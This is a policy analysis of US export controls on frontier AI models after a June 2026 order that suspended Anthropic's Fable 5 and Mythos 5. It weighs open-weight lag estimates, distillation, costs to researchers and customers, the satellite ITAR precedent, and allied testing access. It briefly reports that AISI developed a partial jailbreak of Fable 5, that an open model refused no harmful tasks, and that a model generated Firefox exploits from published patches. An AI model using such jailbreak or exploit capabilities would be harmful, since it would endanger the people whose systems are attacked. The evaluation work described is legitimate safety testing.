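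One reply is that China will take over its AI laboratories whatever the United States does. The National Interest (2025) argues that China is already applying the Manhattan Project's lessons to AI. But the Cairo Review finds that Beijing mostly steers its private laboratories and has good reason not to seize them, since a takeover could drive away researchers and slow their work. If that is right, an American takeover might sacrifice the advantages that China is trying to preserve.

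## How much security would controls buy, and for how long?

A control on a frontier model helps only for the months between the day it takes effect and the day an adversary can use an equally capable model from somewhere else. Even a perfect control on Claude would stop helping once a Chinese laboratory published a model that was just as good at hacking.

The June 2026 order probably did not delay foreign hackers from doing the tasks in Amazon's report, because older models could already do them. The case for the order is stronger for any other tasks that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do. Even for those tasks, a control adds little security if the model's safeguards work, because a foreign hacker with an ordinary account would get little help anyway. It adds much more for a version with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5.

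### How an adversary could get an equal model

A rival laboratory can develop a frontier model by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute had ever seen, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Since two American companies reached this level in the same month, a developer elsewhere could probably follow without stealing anything. In June, the chief executive of Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, predicted that GLM would be "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027, according to Udinmwen's *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (2026). That would be within nine months of Mythos Preview, though his company sells a competing product.

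Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people who could never have built the model can download it. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Within days, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily people could adapt it for hacking, according to a consultant at GuidePoint Security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the tasks the safety group SaferAI gave it, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The United States could not stop such downloads by restricting American publishers, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably spread Chinese models further.

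The evidence on distillation is harder to weigh because none of the sources cited here shows how many months it saves a rival. Some US officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American models, according to Tech Policy Press. Washington debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) notes that Anthropic has also called for action against large-scale copying.

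Timing probably matters a lot, because a laboratory needs access to a model to distill it. The June order took Fable 5 down less than four days after it became public, which left little time to collect answers. A control imposed after two months would come too late to stop much of the copying.

Theft of the weights would be worse, since the thief would have the original model and could remove its safeguards. There is little public evidence of such theft. Even if China has already penetrated the leading American labs, as *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts, copying terabytes of weights out unnoticed is much harder than getting in.

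An adversary can also borrow somebody's account. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that a cheap VPN disguises a user's location, and that the June order did not stop Americans from passing the model's answers to foreigners. The China-linked group that officials suspected of using Mythos may have used someone else's account, though the source did not say how the group got access. Borrowed access is less valuable than the weights, because the provider can notice misuse and close the account.

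### How far behind are open-weight models?

Published weights are the easiest of these routes to measure because anyone can test the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores general ability on a scale meant for comparing models over time. For each major open-weight model, it found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days between them.

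The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because the gap grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the gap on this measure would nearly double, so how much time an American control gains depends partly on Chinese law. China's draft export rules would do little to widen the gap, because they would license open releases almost automatically.

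The gap in hacking seems to be larger. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, but in the network attack it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also had nobody defending them.

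In October the research group Epoch AI tested the newer GLM-5.3 on its index of hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the model matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Epoch AI also measures the gap with a general index that combines many tests, and Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests, eight of which have private questions.

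| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private questions | 8 to 10 months |
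| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's figure is probably lower than Barry's mainly because the two figures measure different abilities. A model can be close to the frontier on average but further behind at hacking, especially after a jump like the one in April. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

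The measured gap also depends on the choice of questions. A developer may train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it more capable. The larger gap on private questions suggests that public tests make open-weight models look better than they are. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated these models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of each one.

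Comparisons over several years are harder still because old tests become too easy, so SemiAnalysis scores each model against the best models of its time. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

Extending a trend line is a poor way to predict the gap. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* discussed a line that showed the gap on one popular index closing on that date. When the day came, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

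Raschka's data also suggests that if Lutnick had kept the June order in force, it could have kept Fable 5's level of general ability out of adversaries' reach for roughly 145 days. By November 4, when that period ended, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5. The controls on Fable 5 actually lasted 18 days. Mythos-level hacking might have stayed out of reach for longer than 145 days, since open-weight models are further behind at hacking.

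### How much time is left?

Suppose open-weight models are seven months behind at hacking, and the government restricts a new model two months after its release. The control can then buy at most five months:

7 months of lag − 2 months already public = 5 months

A control imposed two months after a model's release would provide only one month of security if the lag were three months, and eight months if it were ten. The security from a control imposed before release could last for the whole lag and possibly longer, because these estimates count from the day a closed model became public and, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier.

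An adversary might also find a faster route than waiting for published weights. If there were a 10 percent chance each month that someone steals the model or builds an equal one (the real figure is unknown), the control would have about a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of lasting all five months, and would last about 3.7 full months on average.

A government could restrict every new frontier model in the same way, which would keep adversaries a few months behind for as long as the policy lasted. This would be much more valuable than a single delay, but the policy's drawbacks would also continue.

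### Could defenders patch their systems in time?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. Someone has to find each flaw, a developer has to write and test a fix, and users have to install it.

AI has made finding vulnerabilities much faster, as Project Glasswing showed. Installing the fixes is likely to take longest. A browser can update itself, but a hospital may need to test a patch on its equipment first, and a power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Five months is probably enough time to fix popular, well-maintained software, but too short for old equipment that nobody updates.

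Fixes can also help attackers. The developers of an open-source program such as Firefox often publish a fix in its source code before users receive the update. An attacker can read the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to produce exploits for six Firefox releases. The exploits cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim.

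Those attacks did not require a frontier model, so a control on Claude would not have prevented them. If defenders use a restricted model to find thousands more flaws, they will also publish thousands more fixes for attackers to study. Defenders would then need to get updates to users faster, or hold back the source code until the update was ready.

If the control shuts defenders out too, most of the preparation time is wasted. In the example, attackers would still wait five months for an equal model, but defenders would start using one on the same day as attackers. The control would delay the attacks, but defenders would not have used the frontier model to fix any extra flaws in the meantime. If the government instead let defenders back in after two weeks, they would still have about four and a half months to prepare.

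### Who should keep access?

The security experts who opposed the June order mainly argued that Fable 5 had been doing ordinary defensive work, and that the order took it away from people who obey the law while attackers could go on using other models. According to the R Street Institute, a researcher who had read Amazon's findings said that if national defence was the goal, the government had scored an "own goal".

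Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further. It followed a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks, and it took the agencies to believe that nobody could now keep powerful hacking tools from attackers. That is true of the capabilities open-weight models already have. But these models are several months behind the newest ones in hacking, so restricting the newest models can still deny attackers some capabilities.

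Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web describes how Hugging Face, which hosts them, defended itself with one. Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for authorised security testing and for work with sensitive data. One reply is that attackers adapt faster than hospitals do. A technology company with its own security engineers can make good use of a new model within days, but a hospital with two overworked IT staff probably can't. A release that makes Hugging Face safer could therefore still make the hospital less safe.

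People who favour controls can argue that even a few months matter greatly for the most dangerous abilities. Once an open-weight model has such an ability, it is cheap to use. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older Claude models it matched. There is also no provider to watch for misuse or close an account. Keeping such a tool from criminals for five months could therefore prevent a lot of harm, even if they all got it in the sixth month.

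The argument works differently for biological weapons, because nobody can immunize a population against a new disease in five months. Controls would help mostly by reducing the number of people able to attempt an attack during that time. They can also hinder safety work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that export rules meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk.

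A control would work best against hacking if officials imposed it before release and let as many trustworthy defenders as possible keep access. The June order instead came after release and took effect before officials had exempted anyone, and the first defenders did not get Mythos 5 back for two weeks.

### What can controls do after publication?

Khawam (2026), one of those biosecurity authors, accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

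A useful chokepoint would be something that people still need after downloading the weights, and computing power is the obvious candidate. But restricting it would stop some users much better than others. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would just fit on ten Nvidia H100 chips. The November rule on remote access to chips applies only above the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s. The rule could therefore hinder a Chinese company that wanted to run thousands of hacking agents or train a better model, but not a criminal gang that rented ten chips.

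Export controls could also apply to unpublished improvements to public models, because the EAR's exclusion for published software would not cover them. If an American company tuned GLM-5.2 to attack power grids and did not publish the new weights, BIS could require a licence before the company sent them abroad.

Chips are easier to control than models because they have serial numbers and inspectors can visit the buildings that house them, whereas anyone can copy a weights file without the original going missing. Chip controls also keep some of their force after a model's weights are public, because people still need hardware to run it. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, since developers adapt their algorithms, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police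 it. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the debate focuses too much on chips and too little on cloud services and identity checks. Chatham House wants governments to combine several kinds of control, including limits on access to running models.

The record so far does not settle how well chip controls work. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that denying rivals technology keeps the United States ahead. In Raschka's data, China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, so years of chip controls have not produced a long lead. Without the controls, though, the gap might have closed completely.

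## What would controls cost developers, researchers and customers?

Foreign staff, universities and paying customers would all bear part of the burden of those months of extra security. The best long-run evidence comes from the 15 years when the United States treated commercial satellites as weapons.

### Foreign staff

Many of America's AI researchers came from other countries. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted at the 2019 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at US institutions, 31 percent had taken their first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in India and Europe.

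Newer figures look similar. People from abroad make up 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story.

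None of these figures measures how many people a deemed-export rule would cover. Many of these researchers have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the rule wouldn't apply to them. The share who are still foreign persons is probably well below the 69 percent in the 2019 sample who took their first degree abroad. Researchers from India and China tend to remain foreign persons longest, because US law caps green cards by country and applicants from those two countries face some of the longest queues. BIS would also be least likely to approve licences for the Chinese researchers.

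If BIS required a licence to send frontier weights anywhere abroad, a laboratory would have to sort its staff by immigration status, keep foreign persons away from the weights, and apply for licences for those who needed access. Officials are supposed to settle an application within 90 days. Employers sponsoring an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, already have to certify whether the job needs such a licence, so the laboratory would have to answer this question for every new foreign hire.

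If a laboratory had 300 foreign researchers who each waited 90 days, the waits would total 27,000 days, or about 74 years of one person's time. The real loss would be smaller, since they could do other work while they waited.

It would also depend on how many of them need the weights. Someone who tests how a model behaves can use the same interface as a customer, and using it probably doesn't count as a release of technology under the EAR. Good security would keep most staff away from the weights anyway. But the engineers who train the model often need direct access, and so do interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does.

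Controls might lead some researchers to leave US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the sample who had studied in China and were working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones, despite visa delays and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Researchers evidently tolerate a lot of inconvenience, but losing access to the model they came to build is a much stronger reason to leave.

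A few departures can also matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models.

Recruitment may be the bigger worry. US institutions' share of the conference's researchers fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 percent. This decline happened before any country controlled exports of frontier models, and a deemed-export rule would add to it.

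### Universities

Universities have more protection. The EAR doesn't cover technology or software that comes out of "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily share the results with each other and the researchers have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions on it. A professor can train a model with students from China and India without a licence if the group plans to publish it. A company that funds the work may check the paper for its trade secrets, but the group loses the exclusion if the company can veto publication.

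The exclusion covers the results of research, but not controlled material used in it. If Anthropic lent a university controlled weights so that researchers could look for hidden flaws, a Chinese doctoral student on the project would need a licence to open them, even though anyone could read the paper she helped write.

Researchers can also change their plan to publish, and once they decide to restrict their results, those results become subject to the EAR. Suppose a university group trains a model, discovers that it is good at designing toxins, and keeps the weights private as a precaution. The group would then have to comply with export rules that it would have avoided by publishing the dangerous model.

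The ITAR exclusion is even narrower because it applies only to research at accredited American universities and colleges. The EAR's version can also cover research at a company's laboratory if the researchers are free to publish.

Few universities can afford to train models near the frontier, so most of their research on the strongest models depends on access from companies. The June order would have stopped foreign students from using Fable 5 for any research, even research they meant to publish openly.

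### What customers lost in June, and what they did next

Customers were without Fable 5 for 18 days. Little public evidence shows what this cost them. Legion, the legal software company with Canadian developers, dropped its case before it had to prove how much it had lost. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so many customers could keep working with a weaker one.

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that similar restrictions could come again and could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of how many customers Anthropic lost.

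The precautions are better documented, at least as advice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that companies find every internal tool that could call the two models, including tools that adopt the newest model automatically. It also suggested that they work out which foreign staff could use those tools, and record when they cut off access and what they used instead. HSF Kramer advised companies to review their supplier contracts and contingency plans. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* advised against letting anything critical depend on a single model. Forrester's *Total Recall*, written for technology buyers, added that who can switch a model off, and with how little warning, is a risk unrelated to the model's abilities.

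Many companies already had a second supplier. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot*, published while the model was still offline, cites a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 81 percent of enterprises used three or more model families. But switching between models still takes time. A bank that has spent months testing Claude on loan documents would have to repeat much of that work with GPT.

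Companies that left because of the order are harder to find. Lindy, which makes AI assistants, moved from Anthropic to DeepSeek in June, according to *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, an opinion piece in the Chinese outlet Yicai Global. The timing suggests a link, but the piece attributes the popularity of Chinese models mainly to their low cost, open weights and practical focus. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a June letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the shutdown and Anthropic's own restrictions are "significantly accelerating" businesses' search for AI that nobody else can shut off. That is plausible, but most of the evidence on why companies choose Chinese models points to price.

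### Price or fear?

In April 2026, two months before the June order, the Republican chairmen of two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They reported in November that companies adopt these models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that this is true of both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies.

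The report examines three companies. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. Airbnb and DoorDash say they have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures would miss most of this use. Downloads give a better idea of its size, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model site over a year.

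Much of the uptake of Chinese models began before the US government had forced an American model offline. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company favoured Qwen over ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (March 2026) linked the worldwide uptake of Chinese models to open publication and low prices.

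In early July, just after Fable 5 came back from the shutdown, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said that Kimi K2.6 combined with Fable 5 had beaten a pair of older Claude models in internal tests, at lower cost. Yang (2026), in *DoorDash Investigated for Using China's Kimi to Write Code*, adds that the company was already passing simpler tasks to Kimi. DoorDash was probably not mainly worried about another shutdown, since it was so keen to pair Kimi with Fable 5.

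Fear of losing access could still become more important if the government used export controls this way again. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer or a government changes the terms for newer versions. This protects customers from Chinese restrictions as well as American ones, and the House chairmen say China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An American open-weight model would give the same protection, but the best one came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models.

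The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. If their advice became law and another order like the one in June followed, a federal contractor could lose access to its American model and be barred from using the cheapest replacement.

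### The satellite case

In the mid-1990s, the American satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped investigate failed Chinese rocket launches that had destroyed their satellites. Members of Congress feared the companies' advice had also helped China improve its missiles. In 1998 Congress ordered commercial satellites and their parts to be moved from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's Munitions List, and the change took effect in March 1999.

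Because ITAR still applies to a part after it is built into another product, a French company that put one listed American component in a satellite needed US permission to launch it from China, and had little hope of getting it. Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, began selling a satellite advertised as "ITAR-free", and Chinese rockets launched several. But the satellites contained controlled parts that an American supplier, Aeroflex, had sold without the right licences. Aeroflex paid $8 million in 2013 to settle the case, and Thales Alenia then gave up the product line.

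Meanwhile, American manufacturers' share of world satellite-making revenue fell from roughly 60 percent in the late 1990s to roughly 40 percent by the mid-2000s, according to industry figures. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory, space companies estimated that ITAR had cost them about $600 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 12 times the roughly $50 million a year they spent on compliance. A later Commerce survey estimated lost sales of $1 billion to $2 billion over the four years from 2009 to 2012.

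Those estimates came from companies that wanted looser rules. The controls probably did real damage, but they can't explain the whole fall in market share. American companies had just built two very large satellite networks, Iridium and Globalstar, so the late 1990s were an unusually high baseline. Both networks went bankrupt, and the telecommunications crash reduced orders for new satellites. European manufacturers merged into stronger companies with government support, and a weak euro made their products cheaper around 2000. One American manufacturer, Space Systems/Loral, was again among the leading sellers of large commercial satellites by about 2010, while ITAR still applied.

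In January 2013, President Obama signed a law that allowed satellites to leave the Munitions List, and most commercial ones returned to the EAR in November 2014. The ban on sending them to China stayed. It is hard to judge from the years since what the change achieved, because SpaceX has built thousands of satellites for its own Starlink network and transformed the industry for unrelated reasons.

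AI customers could leave much faster than satellite buyers did. A satellite takes years to order and build, whereas DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. It expected replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, to take up to six months. AI customers could also come back faster if the government lifted the controls, while an operator that has bought a French satellite may keep it for 15 years.

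### Could controls save developers money?

Controls could protect a developer's investment in a model if they prevented distillation. The House report cites a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. According to Bot Mutiny, the report says the agencies judged that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) says American AI companies want Washington to regulate distillation. It also says Chinese models offer about 90 percent of the capability at lower prices. If distillation helps explain those prices, preventing it could win back some customers.

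A general licence requirement for foreigners would be a poor way to do that. The House chairmen say the Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, so they could probably evade the rule while honest foreign customers lost access. Closer checks on accounts that send millions of systematic questions would burden ordinary users much less. The chairmen also attribute the low prices partly to state support and to developers' willingness to sustain heavy losses, and export controls on American models would not change either of these.

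Predictable rules may also cost less than sudden orders. The R Street Institute objects that the June order had no published criteria. With a published rule, a developer could get licences for its staff in advance and build any nationality checks before launch. Its customers could arrange a replacement and agree in their contracts who would pay for a shutdown.

The US export rules on satellites were public and lasted 15 years, and rivals used that time to try to design American parts out of their products. A sudden order does more damage in the first week, but a broad, permanent rule gives foreign customers a reason to switch suppliers permanently. A developer would probably lose least under a predictable, narrow rule, such as one that covered only the weights of the most dangerous models.

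### Large and small companies

Any of these rules would be easier for large companies to bear than for small ones. Suppose a compliance programme costs $2 million a year. A laboratory with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of that revenue on the programme, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 10 percent. In the 2007 satellite survey, the smallest suppliers likewise spent the largest share of their foreign sales on compliance.

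Large companies also have better access to officials. In June, Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department, while Legion had to go to court.

Some small developers could benefit, because a compute threshold would exempt most of them and customers looking for a second supplier might try their models. A young company with one model good enough to need a licence would be worst off. The Economic Innovation Group cites a count that found at least one immigrant founder at 28 of the 43 top American AI companies. Many of these founders are probably citizens by now, but one still on a temporary visa could need a licence to access her own company's weights.

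## What would controls do to cooperation with allies?

The June 2026 order made no exception for people from allied countries, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted, so it applied equally to British government testers and Chinese intelligence officers. Anthropic had already given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). When Lutnick began to relax the controls two weeks later, US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait.

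A government could restrict its strongest models and still exempt its allies, as the United States already does with weapons and classified information. But allies usually have to adopt stricter rules of their own to qualify.

### Who got access in 2026, and when?

Britain had early access to frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them, evaluated Mythos Preview in April. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI also tested Fable 5 before its release, and by July it was testing Mythos 5.

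The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited much longer. Anthropic offered it Mythos at the end of May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms, though some reports treated the offer as access. EU officials needed a secure way to use the model, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that the talks covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems.

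ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. It had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The export controls lasted 18 days, so they can't directly explain most of ENISA's wait. But Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with the US government after they ended, which may have added to the delay.

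It is less clear what the governments of Japan, Canada and Australia could use.

Britain's position then worsened on September 1, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although comparable US organisations had received it. Anthropic did not explain why. Only selected US organisations could use the model after its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

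Later that month, the White House's cyber office asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until US officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official who said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, unless US testers had already finished testing it. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026).

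By October 11 the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had been without assured access for less than three weeks, and the request had no licence requirement behind it. But AISI depends on companies volunteering their models, so an informal request from Washington could shut it out as effectively as an export rule. Ed Newton-Rex, a British AI campaigner, said an institute in this position "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing.

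The EU has more legal power. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to enforce its AI Act against developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act lets it demand access to evaluate them. A strict US licence rule could therefore leave a company with contradictory orders, because the Commission could require access that BIS had not yet allowed. The company might decide it was simplest to stop offering the model in Europe.

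### What did allied governments do about it?

On June 16, four days after the order, French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French AI company Mistral. He also said France's domestic intelligence agency would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) quotes him as saying that France could not "rely solely on the goodwill of certain partners".

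Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be making a mistake if it didn't "build out and diversify", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting a model that a foreign government had just switched off. He wanted Britain to develop its own.

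France can hardly have chosen two suppliers in four days, so Lecornu was probably announcing decisions that officials had been working on for some time, though the order gave him a good argument for them. Replacing Palantir also doesn't give France a frontier model. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also points to extra money for technology in the EU's next long-term budget, but the Commission had proposed that budget in July 2025, almost a year before the order.

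According to the essay, Europe cannot achieve full technological independence, but its governments are likely to move national security data onto their own systems while businesses keep using American ones. If so, the United States would keep most of its customers but lose some of the government agencies it most needs to work with.

### How existing rules exempt friends

| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What they must do |
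|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, issued in 2025 and since rescinded | Organisations based in 18 countries | Store the weights securely and keep them within the group |
| ITAR exemption for Australia and the UK, since 2024 | Approved organisations in the two countries | Follow national export laws comparable to America's |
| Sharing of classified information | Governments that US officials trust with it, usually under a security agreement | Protect it about as well as the United States does, and get permission before passing it on |
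| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42 member states | Put the agreed items on their own control lists |

The Diffusion Rule was the only one of these written for AI models. It let a company send controlled weights without a licence to an organisation based in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK or one of ten EU countries. Any parent company had to be based in this group too. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), the recipient had to certify that it would not pass the weights to anyone outside the group. The recipient also had to meet US standards for cybersecurity and staff vetting.

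The exemption was easy to use because allied governments didn't have to change their laws. But it left out 17 EU members, and BIS would normally have refused licences to organisations based in them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, probably couldn't have obtained a copy of the weights because its headquarters are in Athens and Greece was one of the 17, although a company in Munich could have.

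The rule did not restrict hosted access. BIS could adapt it by exempting accounts that belong to organisations from listed countries. A provider can check where a company is registered and who owns it much more easily than it can check the citizenship of every employee.

Before the ITAR exemption for Australia and the UK took effect in September 2024, the State Department had to certify that both countries had export controls comparable to America's and would exempt American exporters in return. Australia passed a law that makes it an offence to give controlled technology to many foreigners inside Australia without a permit, much like the US deemed-export rule.

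If the State Department put a frontier model on the Munitions List and AISI wanted its weights, the laboratory would first check the exemption's list of excluded technologies. It would then confirm that AISI was an approved user, keep the transfer within the three countries and record it. The exemption also covers defense services, so it could apply to hosted access if the State Department treated such access as a defense service. It would probably not cover a British engineer employed by a laboratory in San Francisco, because she would not be an approved user herself. The State Department could also remove frontier models from the exemption by adding them to the excluded list. Canada has an older and narrower exemption, and Japan and the EU countries have nothing comparable.

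If the model were classified, officials could share it as they share intelligence. They mark some documents as closed to all foreigners and others as releasable to named countries, such as the Five Eyes. The same markings could apply to weights or to a model's answers. Hosted access would suit this arrangement because cleared analysts in London or Canberra could use a model on a shared secret network without receiving the weights. But a British hospital couldn't use the model, and AISI would have trouble publishing its findings.

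Wassenaar works differently. Its members agree on what to control, then decide for themselves whom to license. They include Russia but not China, and they act only by consensus. In 2013 they agreed to control tools for creating and running "intrusion software", which includes many kinds of malware. Security researchers objected that the wording would also cover ordinary defensive work, so the members revised it in 2017. The US version took effect only in 2022. Open-weight models catch up with the frontier in months, so a process this slow would be useless for controlling a particular model.

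In September 2024, BIS imposed controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment without waiting for agreement under the Wassenaar Arrangement, and it exempted countries that adopted equivalent controls. It could do the same for model weights. Japan, for example, would qualify for the exemption once Japanese law stopped companies from sending the weights on to China.

According to the German Marshall Fund, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI proposed a US-led coalition to G7 leaders in June, with binding safety rules, shared access to advanced models and common controls on chips. Such a coalition could move faster than the Wassenaar Arrangement because Russia would not have a veto.

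### Why joint testing needs access

AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5 and developed a jailbreak, though not a universal one, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Under a rule like the June order, Anthropic would have needed a licence before AISI could test the model.

If AISI had needed a licence to test Fable 5's safeguards, it might have received one two months after the model's public launch. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch, and BIS can take up to 90 days to decide on a licence.

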